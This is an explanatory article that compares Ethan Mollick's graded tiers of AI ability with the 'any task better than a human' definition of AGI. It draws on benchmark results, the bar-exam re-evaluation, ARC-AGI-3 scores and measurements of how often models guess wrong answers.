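# Graded definitions of AGI: focused intelligence, weak AGI and co-intelligence compared with the "any task better than a human" standard

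## The four tiers and where they come from

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a machine whose abilities are as broad as a person's. Many of the leading AI companies explicitly aim to build one, but they don't agree on what would count. Some people use the term for a "superhuman machine god", and others for the slightly more modest idea of a machine that can do any task better than a human (the any-task standard). The any-task standard is all-or-nothing and doesn't name the stages before AGI.

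Ethan Mollick, a management professor at the Wharton School of the University of Pennsylvania, proposed names for the four tiers in a short list near the end of *Superhuman?*, an essay he published on 12 May 2024 in his newsletter, One Useful Thing. The top tier is AGI by the any-task standard, followed by weak AGI, artificial focused intelligence and co-intelligence.

### AI in May 2024

Mollick was writing about chatbots built on large language models (LLMs), programs trained on vast amounts of text to continue whatever a user types. OpenAI's GPT-4 had been the best of them since early 2023, and by the time of the essay Google's Gemini Advanced and Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus were in the same class.

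AI systems in 2024 could not work alone for long. *30 Months on the Exponential (in Charts)* (Mollick, 2026) cites measurements by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. They show that AI that year could succeed half the time at tasks that take a person about four minutes. By April 2026, it could do the same for tasks that take a person 17 hours.

Even within those four minutes, GPT-4's results were uneven. Mollick noted that it could give a good medical diagnosis and then get the simple arithmetic wrong when writing the prescription. Outside judges preferred its startup ideas to those of business students, but it struggled to code a complex product without human help.

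### The list

Mollick numbers the tiers from the most demanding down.

1. AGI is "a machine that can do any task better than a human." A single task at which people still do better is enough to fail it. Mollick wrote that no AI of 2024 came close: none beat people at even most tasks.
2. Weak AGI is a machine that "beats an average human expert at all the tasks in their job", though only for some jobs. An AI that did everything an ordinary tax adviser does, and did it better, would qualify even if it could not teach a class. Mollick knew of no such system in use. He told readers to watch some aspects of legal work, some types of coaching, and customer service.
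3. Artificial focused intelligence (focused intelligence, for short) is AI that beats an average expert at one "clearly defined, important, and intellectually challenging task". Mollick adds a practical sign: you would rather consult the AI than an expert picked at random, although the best people would still beat it. He thought AI was "likely already here" in aspects of medicine, writing, law, consulting and some other fields.
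4. Co-intelligence is people and AI working together: "Humans working with AI often exceed the best performance of either alone." Mollick took this to be the ordinary way of using AI well in 2024. He suspected that in very few cognitively demanding jobs would AI be of no use at all, if only as something to bounce ideas off.

The verdict in May 2024 was that AI had achieved co-intelligence, had probably achieved focused intelligence in parts of several professions, and had not achieved either of the upper two tiers.

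### Tasks, jobs and the average expert

Weak AGI and focused intelligence compare AI with the same human benchmark, but weak AGI covers one job while focused intelligence covers one task. The distinction therefore depends heavily on how "job" and "task" are defined.

Labour economists define a task as a unit of work activity that produces some output, and a skill as a capability that a worker brings to tasks. Comparing a machine with a person also requires output that somebody can judge. Cedefop, the EU's vocational training agency, repeats the International Labour Organization's 2008 definition of a job as the set of tasks and duties that one person performs, or is meant to perform, for an employer or in self-employment.

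A job usually involves more than its most impressive task. In *The Shape of AI*, a December 2025 essay, Mollick imagines an AI that is superhuman at analysis and at making slides, and argues that it still could not do a consultant's job. Consultants also have to get the many parties to a decision to agree, and work out the unwritten rules that determine what a client really needs.

The boundaries between tasks are partly a matter of choice. "Diagnose the patient" could mean naming the most likely disease from a written case, or conducting the whole consultation, starting with deciding what to ask. An AI might outperform a human at the first task but not the second. A claim of focused intelligence therefore doesn't mean much without a precise definition of the task.

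The average expert is the typical qualified practitioner, as opposed to a layperson or the best in the field. The choice of opponent can change a result completely. OpenAI reported that GPT-4 had scored in the 90th percentile on the bar exam, the licensing test for American lawyers. Mollick cites a re-examination that put it in the 69th percentile of everyone who sat the exam, and in the 48th percentile of those who passed. Only people who pass can go on to practise, so the last figure is the nearest of the three to a comparison with an average expert, and it has GPT-4 just below the middle. (It is still only an exam. Passing the bar, as Mollick says, does not make anyone a good lawyer.)

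Mollick uses a looser standard in the first half of the essay, where "superhuman" covers AI that is better than most humans "or even most experts". His examples include a chatbot that out-argued average debaters and a medical model that outscored primary care doctors, but only the doctors are experts at the task. The tiers he later defines are stricter than some of these examples.

### The jagged frontier

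The tiers build on an idea that predates the essay. Mollick and his co-authors coined the phrase "jagged frontier" in 2023 for the uneven boundary of AI ability, where tasks that look equally hard to people fall on different sides. The book site for *Co-Existence* (Mollick, 2026) explains it with a map. The tasks that are easiest for a person are at the centre, harder ones are further out, and a wall surrounds everything AI does well. The wall juts far out in some directions and cuts in close to the centre in others, rather than forming the circle one would expect.

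The phrase comes from *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, an experiment first released as a Harvard Business School working paper in September 2023. The journal *Organization Science* published it in March 2026, according to *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (2026) from the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard. The researchers recruited 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group and randomly assigned them to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 plus a short course on writing prompts.

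About half of the consultants developed a new shoe for a niche market in 18 steps, from brainstorming to a press release. Those with GPT-4 completed 12.2% more of the steps and worked 25.1% faster than those without it. Human graders gave the unaided group an average of 4.4 out of 10 and the two GPT-4 groups 5.7 and 5.9.

The other half advised a fictional chief executive on which of the company's brands had the most potential for growth. The spreadsheet seemed to contain everything they needed, but details in the interview notes showed that the obvious reading of it was wrong. Without AI, 84.5% of consultants got the answer right, compared with 70.6% with GPT-4 and 60% with GPT-4 and the short course. The GPT-4 groups' recommendations still scored higher for coherence, which may be the most worrying result in the study because the work looked better but was more often wrong.

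The experiment is limited as evidence about AI ability in general. The researchers designed the brand task so that GPT-4 would struggle with it, and tested it beforehand to make sure. This shows that such tasks exist within a consultant's normal work, but not how common they are. GPT-4 also never worked alone, so the study separates tasks where AI *helps a person* from tasks where it does harm, while Mollick's map separates what AI does well by itself from what it doesn't. These boundaries can differ, because a tool that is worse than its user may still help catch mistakes. The upper three tiers depend on the boundary in Mollick's map, because they compare a machine with a person.

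The frontier has moved a long way since then. In an interview with Sana Labs, Mollick recalled that early chatbots miscounted the letters in "strawberry" and struggled with International Mathematical Olympiad problems. Both gaps closed with reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Yet in October 2026 Mollick still described the frontier as jagged, with AI having gone from terrible to superhuman at mathematics in 30 months while remaining bad at long-form writing. According to *Co-Existence*, AI can write a legal brief as good as an expensive attorney's but can't reliably count the objects in a picture.

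Researchers at Google DeepMind have since proposed a way to put a number on this. Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, start from a human baseline for each task $i$, with mean score $\mu_i$ and standard deviation $\sigma_i$. A model that scores $x_i$ gets

$$z_i = \frac{x_i - \mu_i}{\sigma_i},$$

its distance from the human average in units of human variation. They cap $z_i$ at a limit such as 3 in either direction, so that one freakish result can't swamp the others. The jaggedness index is then the spread of these values over $N$ tasks:

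$$J = \sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(z_i - \bar z)^2}.$$

Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 1.99 on a mathematics contest and −1.02 on a set of visual puzzles, which gives $J = 1.50$. Its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 2.29 and 0.47, and $J$ fell to 0.91. With two tasks, this is only a worked example. The baselines also differ, since the mathematics score is relative to experts and the puzzle score to people in general.

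The formula gives $J = 0$ for any model that is ahead of people, or behind them, by the same margin everywhere. Jaggedness is therefore separate from level, and a machine could meet the any-task standard while remaining very jagged, as long as its lowest point was above human level. The writer Tomas Pueyo has made roughly this point, asking why it should matter that AI is *relatively* bad at something if AI keeps improving and people don't. Mollick answers in *The Shape of AI* that some gaps may not close on schedule. His main example is that language models do not permanently learn from new tasks as they do them, and a very capable AI with that gap might never quite be able to do everything people do.

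### From uneven ability to tiers

When a person does one task well, that is decent evidence that they can do others. Someone who can parse a difficult contract can probably advise a client about it, and professional exams rely on that inference. In *Superhuman?*, Mollick argues that the inference fails for AI because the processes that produce its answers are so unlike human thought. An AI may parse the contract better than most lawyers but be useless at the lawyer's next task. Mollick compares AI to an alien intelligence with its own strengths and limits.

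If so, the any-task standard is a poor measure of progress, because the result is "not yet" whether AI beats experts at nothing or at hundreds of things. Mollick therefore argues that the standard may keep people from noticing areas where AI is already better than they are, and may also make people seem more replaceable than they are.

Mollick's essay compares ten models on two very different measures. One is the MMLU, a benchmark of hard multiple-choice questions across many subjects, and the other is the Arena leaderboard, where users pick the better of two chatbots' answers. The scores had a correlation of 0.89, and he concluded that many measures reflected some underlying ability. This is compatible with jagged ability, because the correlation shows only that models that did better on the quiz also tended to please users more. Jaggedness concerns how a single model's abilities vary across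 tasks, compared with how human abilities vary. Every model could improve on everything from year to year and still have weak spots where people have none.

The tiers depend on a system's profile across tasks, which benchmarks show poorly. Mollick notes that test questions leak into the training data, that some of the MMLU's answers are wrong, and that nobody knows whether going from 84% to 85% is as hard as going from 40% to 41%. The economist Joshua Gans raises a more basic problem in *Artificial Jagged Intelligence*. A benchmark samples one mix of tasks, but every organisation has its own, so he argues that a system that looks reliable on average can fail at the tasks a particular workflow uses most.

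Mollick proposed the tiers in a newsletter, in a few sentences each, without a test for whether an AI has reached them. He did not specify how many experts an AI has to beat, by what margin, or who decides that a task is important. He acknowledged this gap and, because nearly all the benchmarks of 2024 measured either coding or general knowledge, asked for new ones set by experts in each academic and professional field. He saw these as perhaps the only way to tell when AGI is getting close. Without them, he based his judgement that AI had probably reached focused intelligence in medicine or law on a handful of studies and his experience of using the models.

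## What "any task better than a human" requires

Mollick gave the any-task standard in a single phrase, and it translates directly into a formula. Let $T$ be the set of all tasks, $P_M(t)$ the machine's performance on task $t$, and $P_H(t)$ a human's performance on the same task. The machine is AGI if

$$P_M(t) > P_H(t) \quad \text{for every } t \in T.$$

This standard is very demanding because it covers every task. Suppose a machine had a 99% chance of beating people at any given task, independently of how it did at the others. It would have a 37% chance of beating them at all of 100 tasks, and about one chance in 23,000 of beating them at all of 1,000. Real abilities tend to be correlated, so the true odds would be better, but they would still shrink as the number of tasks grew.

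A claim that a system meets this standard is much easier to refute than to confirm, because one counterexample refutes it and no finite series of tests covers every task. In Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026), Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the University of New South Wales's AI institute, was confident that people would find such counterexamples, in the form of trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and OpenAI's newest model can't.

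Taken literally, the standard is not met if a machine only ties with a human. Two competent players of noughts and crosses always draw, so no machine can be better at it than a competent adult. A sensible version of the standard has to accept "as well as" for tasks that people already do perfectly.

### What the wording leaves open

Let $d(t)$ be the date on which machines overtake people at task $t$ for good. If one machine combines all of these abilities as soon as they exist, AGI arrives at

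$$D = \max_{t \in T} d(t),$$

the date on which the last task falls. Tougher human opponents or extra tasks can move $D$ later but never earlier. Much of the disagreement about when AGI will arrive is therefore disagreement about what to put into the formula.

The standard depends on which human the machine is compared with. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) uses a well-educated adult, while METR's *AGI* reserves the term for AI that works at an expert level. The most demanding choice is the best person in the world at each task, so that one machine has to outdo the best surgeon at surgery and the best novelist at novels. No human comes close to that. Mollick writes only "a human" in his Tier 1, but this can't sensibly mean an average adult, because his next two tiers use the average expert. A machine that beat ordinary adults at everything might still lose to the typical professional in every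 field, and it would then be AGI without being weak AGI. For the tiers to stay in order, "a human" has to mean at least the average expert at each task.

The set of tasks matters even more. Older ideas of machine intelligence often included physical work. Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* recalls the computer scientist Marvin Minsky predicting in 1970 that machines would soon "read Shakespeare, grease a car, play office politics, tell a joke, have a fight." It also describes the "coffee test", often credited to Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, in which a machine has to enter a stranger's home and make a pot of coffee. METR counts only non-physical work, including complex projects that take months. Mollick's wording doesn't exclude physical tasks, so on a literal reading AGI also requires capable robots. *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets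 Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 41% on the robotics benchmark Ember-0 in November 2026. The previous best was 20%, so the robotics requirement may be met sooner than once seemed likely, but it hasn't been met yet.

Some tasks would make AGI impossible under this standard if they counted. *What will remain for people to do* points out that people may prefer certain services to come from a human being, and that other services may need a person to exercise moral judgement. No machine, however able, can comfort someone as a person who has also lost a parent. Anyone who thinks AGI is possible must be leaving such tasks out of $T$, usually without saying so.

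Mollick's phrase doesn't mention cost either. An AI that prepared better tax returns than an accountant at fifty times the price would pass that test. Adding a price condition delays the date, though perhaps not by much, since the cost of a given level of AI performance has tended to fall quickly. It matters more for employment than for ability. (Even a machine that was better at everything could leave people with work, because it may be efficient to give them the tasks at which they are least far behind.)

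Whether a machine meets the standard also depends on what help it is allowed. If an expert has to check and correct the output, the result belongs under co-intelligence. Help from software is harder to classify. A language model needs a surrounding program, usually called a harness, to store its notes, run its code and feed the results back to it. A model tested with the best available harness would meet the standard sooner than one tested with a bare harness. Since people also use notebooks and calculators, it seems reasonable to allow the machine its tools, as long as the people it competes with get theirs.

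### Older and looser definitions

The physicist Mark Gubrud used the term "artificial general intelligence" in a 1997 paper on nanotechnology and international security, but hardly anyone noticed. A group of researchers came up with it again in 2001 and 2002, according to Huxiu's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026), a Chinese essay on why people still won't call GPT-6 AGI. They wanted a title for a book about machines with general abilities, at a time when even spam filters were called AI. Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, suggested the term. The group learned of Gubrud's paper only around 2005.

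Gubrud's definition, which METR quotes, covers AI systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed" and can reason with general knowledge. They must also be usable in "essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" that would otherwise need a human intelligence. This is weaker than the any-task standard because a system only has to rival people and be usable, not outperform them, "essentially any" allows for a few exceptions, and the work is industrial or military. Gubrud's definition is stricter in one respect, because it requires a level of internal complexity and speed, while the any-task standard concerns only results.

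OpenAI's charter, from 2018, reserves the term for highly autonomous systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work." The important change is from "any" to "most". If $w_t$ is the economic value of task $t$, a natural way to write the charter's condition is

$$\frac{\sum_{t} w_t \, \mathbf{1}[P_M(t) > P_H(t)]}{\sum_{t} w_t} > \frac{1}{2},$$

where the indicator $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the machine wins at the task and 0 if it doesn't. A failure now costs only its share of the total. The any-task date is the *maximum* of the dates on which individual tasks fall, while the charter's date is roughly their *median*, weighted by value. These could be decades apart. One stubborn task can delay the maximum indefinitely and barely move the median.

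Weighting tasks by economic value also causes problems. Rebecca Johnson, a researcher on AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, told Information Age that what counts as economically valuable depends on wages, regulation and what societies choose to reward, and that the definition puts productivity above qualities such as care and ethical judgement. The weights may also shift as AI improves. If a task becomes cheap once machines can do it, the work that still needs people will make up a larger share of what the economy pays for, and "most economically valuable work" will become a harder standard to meet. OpenAI has also described AGI as AI that is "generally smarter than humans", which drops the weights but is even vaguer. Johnson responded by asking, "Which humans? Smarter at what?"

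Other definitions avoid comparing performance on tasks. METR cites press reports of a financial definition shared by Microsoft and OpenAI, under which AGI would be a system that generates $100 billion in profits. That would be easy to check, but a very profitable narrow product could meet it. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from ARC Prize, a foundation that builds tests of general intelligence, defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Here "any" applies to learning, so a machine with every skill already built in but no ability to learn new ones might pass Mollick's test for a while and still fail this one.

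The loosest view doesn't require human-level ability. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, treats generality and ability as separate dimensions. A calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general but barely articulate. Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, quotes his conclusion: "We got AGI when we started to have language." Agüera y Arcas adds that many people who say AGI today mean what used to be called superintelligence. This seems true of the any-task standard, which demands both full generality and superhuman ability, although the researchers who popularised the term AGI expected general machines to come before superhuman ones.

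### Forecasts depend on the wording

The dates Mollick gave in May 2024 came from a 2023 survey of AI researchers. One Useful Thing reported an average expected date of 2047 for AGI and a 10% chance of it by 2027. More exactly, 2047 was the year by which the combined forecast reached 50%. Respondents estimated when unaided machines would be able to do every task better *and more cheaply* than human workers, which is a stricter standard on two of the open questions.

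The same survey asked when machines would be able to take over every occupation completely, and the 50% date was 2116, 69 years after the 2047 date for every task. This gap makes little sense, because an occupation is made up of tasks, so machines that could do every task better and more cheaply could also do every occupation. The researchers' answers depended heavily on how the question described the goal, which is a good reason not to take 2047 too seriously, even as a record of what experts believed.

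The survey is now mostly a historical record. The respondents answered when GPT-4 was the best model available, and the year to which they gave a 10% chance is about to begin. More recent predictions are no easier to compare. According to Huxiu, three OpenAI executives gave different answers in September 2026 about how close AGI was. One said it would come before the end of the year, one said it was 80% complete, and the third treated it as a matter of the company's mission and spirit.

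### The claims of September 2026

The third executive was Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, and at a press briefing Brockman said it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". He suggested that in a few years people might look back and date the creation of AGI to about this time, and perhaps to this model. A few days later Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote that "AGI has arrived".

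Neither gave a test. Siegler notes in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* that Brockman called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" at the same briefing. When asked whether this was a formal declaration, Brockman replied that the term no longer had any bearing on OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft. That agreement once had a clause that AGI would trigger, and this was the one setting in which somebody would have had to define AGI precisely. The companies have since replaced the clause with a fixed term. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had recently dismissed the term AGI as an "irrelevant marketing term".

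Astra could do a wide range of tasks. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) lists laying out a circuit board, building a 3D city scene, drafting a tax return and helping to improve a result on the gaps between prime numbers. But the any-task standard depends on what a machine can't do, and a launch announcement is a poor source of that information.

The AGI Society, which is the research community's own association, went through the evidence a week after the launch. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) compares Astra's results with tests of general intelligence that researchers have proposed over the decades. They include:

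- Turing's imitation game, in which a machine has to converse like a person
- the Lovelace Test, in which it has to create something its designers can't account for
- the coffee test
- Nilsson's employment test, based on the jobs people ordinarily do
- ten varied tasks chosen by Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of claims about AI, and Miles Brundage, who counted success at eight or more as strong evidence of generality.

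The society found that no generally accepted test exists and that nobody had tried Astra itself on several of the proposed dimensions. For the imitation game and the Lovelace Test, its table lists only evidence from earlier GPT models. The available scores were very uneven. OpenAI reported 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, but 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of using a computer, and 41.4% on AutomationBench. These percentages aren't comparisons with people, so a low one doesn't prove that a human would do better, but they show that one can infer little about the whole set $T$ from the best result in it.

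The AGI Society also raised a question about the word "machine". Within days of the claims, OpenAI announced a proof for the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow. A more capable internal model had found the proof, and Astra then formalised and verified it. The any-task standard requires a single machine that can do everything, but it is easy to credit one model with the achievements of a company's whole range of models.

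### ARC-AGI-3 and the choice of setup

Brockman's favourite evidence was ARC-AGI-3, a set of turn-based games that ARC Prize launched in March 2026. Players aren't told the rules or the goal and have to work out both by trying things. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public, without selecting them for skill at puzzles, and found that people could solve every game. ARC-AGI-3 is a good test of the any-task standard because anything short of a full score means ordinary people can still do something the machine can't.

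The foundation reports results from two setups. In the standard setup, every company's model uses the same simple interface and carries forward only the notes it writes. The adapted setup also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condenses long histories. OpenAI had argued for these two features in July in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). Its example was a game in which no leading model on the public leaderboard had got past the first level, but GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels with both features on.

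| Model (2026) | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon, October | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2, November | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, November | 70.3% | 100% |

The figures for GPT-6 Astra come from ARC Prize's analysis, and most of the others come from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*. The adapted score for Claude Fable 5.2 comes from ARC Prize's results page, which gives one score per model without naming the setup. The same page lists Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.1%, presumably also in the adapted setup.

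The setup changes the ranking as well as the scores, with Claude Fable 5.2 ahead in one column and GPT-6.2 Astra in the other. OpenAI advertises the 99.9% on its *GPT-6 Astra* launch page. ARC Prize believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games in the standard setup, but the adapted setup looks like the fairer comparison for the any-task standard. Human players remember what they were thinking a move ago, and Mollick's wording doesn't rule out a machine doing the same.

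Even so, a perfect score would only show that a machine can solve the games as people can. ARC Prize judges whether it is *better* by comparing the number of actions it takes on each level with the median for the people who completed that level. In the adapted setup, GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than that median on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient. But if each level is a task, the remaining 4% are enough to fail the strict standard. GPT-6 Astra would fall further short if the standard also considered price. The run that scored 99.9% cost $18,817. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $12.78 per game before bonuses, so the same money would have paid for about 1,470 human attempts.

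ARC Prize called Astra a major milestone but said "we are not claiming that it is AGI". When it launched ARC-AGI-3, it had warned that a top score would not prove AGI, because the games are closed and predictable in ways the real world is not. Marcus (2026) agreed in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* and expected plenty of problems with open-ended real tasks. ARC Prize plans a successor to ARC-AGI-3 for early 2027, aimed at inventing new ideas.

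### Whether any system qualifies

No system meets the strict wording. Physical tasks alone rule out every current model, and models still fall short when those tasks are excluded. Mowshowitz found that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but has great difficulty working out what its user wants, which a competent assistant does all day. Mollick reported in 2026 an inability to count the objects in a picture reliably, which is the sort of failure Walsh had in mind. Huxiu's essay also argues that the dispute would have ended if AI had really crossed the threshold. This argument is weak because people who agree on every fact about Astra can still disagree about the word "AGI".

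The question is open on looser readings. If the machine is compared with an average adult on purely cognitive tasks and may use any software at any price, counterexamples still exist but are getting harder to find. ARC-AGI-3 was one of the best until September. Brockman's view is at least arguable on the charter's definition, but it has been neither established nor refuted, because nobody has measured what share of economically valuable work Astra does better than people. Johnson would not call Astra AGI on any reading until there is a definition stable enough to measure it against.

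Agüera y Arcas thinks that, on the loosest reading, AGI arrived years ago. Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, disagrees, arguing that a truly intelligent system shouldn't have to read the whole internet first. More test scores won't resolve that disagreement, because Bach objects to how the machine acquired its abilities, which the any-task standard doesn't cover.

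## Focused intelligence: better than the average expert at one task

Focused intelligence is much easier to establish than AGI because it concerns one task instead of all of them. Mollick's description in One Useful Thing sets five conditions. The task must be clearly defined, important and intellectually challenging; the AI must beat an average expert at it; and the best people must still beat the AI.

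### Hard cases for the definition

A task is clearly defined if people can agree on whether somebody has done it well. "Give good legal advice" is not clearly defined, since two competent lawyers may disagree about which of two letters is better. "List every clause in this contract that lets the supplier raise its prices" is clearly defined but matters less, because making a task easier to judge often means removing what made it important.

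The condition also favours AI. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) reviewed comparisons between AI and human experts. It concluded that AI had overtaken experts on a growing set of bounded, well-specified tasks whose results are easy to evaluate, while people kept their lead on long projects and truly new problems. A claim of focused intelligence therefore tends to cover the part of an expert's work where AI is strongest.

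The requirement that a task be "intellectually challenging" excludes what a pocket calculator does. Long division is clearly defined and important, and a calculator does it better than any accountant, but nobody would call that focused intelligence. Dividing large numbers is laborious for a person but not challenging, because a patient schoolchild can follow the procedure. It seems best to judge the challenge by the training and judgement a person needs. Otherwise a task might stop counting as challenging as soon as a machine could do it, and no AI could qualify for long.

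Chess engines are harder to classify. Chess is clearly defined, challenging and important at least to professional players, and an engine easily beats the average grandmaster. The engine fails only the last condition, because no human can beat it. It isn't weak AGI either, since it doesn't do the rest of a chess professional's job, which includes teaching, writing and preparing other players. Mollick's tiers don't include a narrow system that is better than every human, but some other graded schemes do.

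Taken literally, the last condition means that an AI could lose focused intelligence by improving. A program that read a certain kind of scan better than 95% of radiologists would no longer qualify once a new version overtook the other 5%. It is more sensible to treat Mollick's remark about the best people as a description of AI in 2024 than as a requirement, so that focused intelligence has a minimum level of performance but no maximum.

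### The average expert and the random expert

"Beats an average expert" can mean two things. If the AI scores $x$ and a randomly chosen expert scores $h$, it could mean that the AI beats the mean score, or that it beats more than half of the experts:

$$x > \mathbb{E}[h] \qquad \text{or} \qquad P(h < x) > \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

An AI can beat the mean score of a group of experts and still do worse than most of them. Suppose nine out of ten tax advisers score 80 on some task and the tenth scores 0. The mean is 72, so an AI that scores 75 beats it but scores lower than nine of the ten advisers. A client who chose an adviser at random would usually do better than with the AI, but a client who especially wanted to avoid the tenth adviser might still prefer the AI.

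Mollick's practical test is whether you would rather consult the AI than a random expert. It is useful because it accounts for this kind of risk, but the answer can also depend on things unrelated to ability. People may prefer an AI because it is cheap and available at midnight, or prefer a lawyer because they can sue a lawyer. The test works for focused intelligence only if price, convenience and legal responsibility are the same for the AI and the expert.

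### The bar exam

The drop in GPT-4's bar exam percentile from the 90th to the 48th shows how much the comparison group matters. In March 2023, OpenAI announced that the model had scored 298 out of 400 on a simulated exam. Most states that use the exam require 270 to pass.

The re-examination Mollick cited is *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance* (Martínez, 2024). Martínez first took the score of 298 as given and asked whom GPT-4 had outscored. The organisation that writes the exam doesn't publish percentiles, but OpenAI's figure matches a chart for the February exam in Illinois. Most February candidates failed in July, and they score much lower than first-time candidates. The equivalent July chart puts the same score at about the 68th percentile.

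Martínez then estimated how GPT-4 compared with first-time candidates, and with the candidates who passed, by assuming that scores follow a normal distribution.

| Comparison group | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Essays |
|---|---|---|---|
| February candidates | 90th | 95th | 69th |
| July candidates | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| First-time candidates | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| Candidates who passed | 48th | 69th | 15th |

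GPT-4's answers are the same in every row. The last drop follows from removing everyone who failed. If a share $F(s)$ of first-time candidates scored below GPT-4 and a share $F(c)$ scored below the pass mark $c$, GPT-4's position among those who passed is

$$\frac{F(s) - F(c)}{1 - F(c)} \approx \frac{0.62 - 0.30}{1 - 0.30} \approx 0.46.$$

The 30% is what the estimated distribution implies. (The paper's abstract has the 48th percentile and its detailed results have the 45th, so the exact figure is a little uncertain.)

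GPT-4 scored far below the average successful candidate on the bar exam's essays, the part closest to lawyers' daily work. On the multiple-choice questions, its score was either just below or well above average for successful candidates, depending on the prompt. When Martínez simply told it to answer each question, it got 70.9% right, which is the 48th percentile of people who passed. With a detailed prompt and worked examples, it got 79.5% right, which is the 82nd percentile.

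The researchers who first gave GPT-4 the exam reject the lower percentile, according to VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?*. The candidates who passed are also an imperfect stand-in for the average lawyer. Martínez points out that candidates gain little from scoring above the pass mark, so many may not have tried to.

### Guessing when the answer is unknown

An AI can score higher than the average expert and still be a bad adviser if it makes up an answer when it doesn't have one. A decent lawyer who can't remember a filing deadline will admit it and check, but a chatbot may invent a date and present it as confidently as the rest of its answer.

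*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test of this for Artificial Analysis, an independent firm that benchmarks AI models. The questions cover law, health, business, software, science and the humanities. Each has one short, exact answer and is meant to be hard enough that only an expert in the field would know it. The model can't search the web or use any other tool. The researchers tell it that abstaining is better than being wrong, so it should answer only if it is confident.

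A second model then sorts the answers into four groups. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke in particular units, and the right answer is 24.8. An answer of "25" is partially correct, "28.0" is incorrect, and a model that replies that it isn't certain has not attempted the question. With $i$ incorrect answers, $p$ partially correct ones and $a$ abstentions, the guessing rate is

$$\text{guessing rate} = \frac{i}{i + p + a}.$$

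Artificial Analysis's "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among the questions that the model failed to get right. The name makes it easy to misread as the share of all the model's answers that are wrong, but the formula doesn't count correct answers.

The rate varied widely among the leading models in autumn 2026. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) put it at 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon, and 50% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. Three weeks later, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra, even though it gave more correct answers than any other model except Claude Fable 5.2.

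A model can have both high accuracy and a high guessing rate. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* lists Claude Fable 5.2 with 79% of answers correct and a net score of 67. The net score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of incorrect ones, so Fable answered about 12% of all questions incorrectly. Its guessing rate was about 57%, which is the share of incorrect answers among the 21% of questions it did not get right. The table fills in missing figures for the other models the same way and marks derived figures with "about".

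| Model | Correct | Guessing rate | Wrong, as a share of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | 4% | about 2% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58% | 11% | about 5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | about 65% | 50% | about 17% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | about 57% | about 12% |

Fable has a higher guessing rate than Opus but gives fewer wrong answers, because it has fewer gaps in its knowledge to guess about.

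Which of these models is the best adviser depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. Suppose each correct answer earns 1 point and each wrong answer loses $k$ points. For every 100 questions, Fable then scores $79 - 12k$ and Carbon scores $58 - 5k$, so Carbon overtakes Fable once $k$ exceeds 3. At $k = 10$, which doesn't seem excessive for drug doses, Argon beats them both even though it gives the fewest correct answers. The net score uses $k = 1$, so it suits low-stakes questions better than medicine.

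The guessing rate is a limited measure of trustworthiness because it can't separate a guess from a sincere mistake, such as a false claim that was common in the training data. It also describes models without a search engine, though a careful person would use them with one. And the test compares models with one another, not with experts. Margondai and colleagues write that human experts typically know the limits of their competence in a way that current models don't. That is plausible for a model that guesses 59% of the time, but Argon guesses only 4% of the time, so the claim is doubtful for AI in general.

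Other measures are also called hallucination rates. Fortune (2026) reported, based on archived copies of the page, that OpenAI's launch post for GPT-6 Astra gave a hallucination rate of 4.2% and, about three hours later, 2%. The same model has a rate of 50% on AA-Omniscience. These figures can't refer to the same measure, and a rate is hard to interpret without knowing its denominator.

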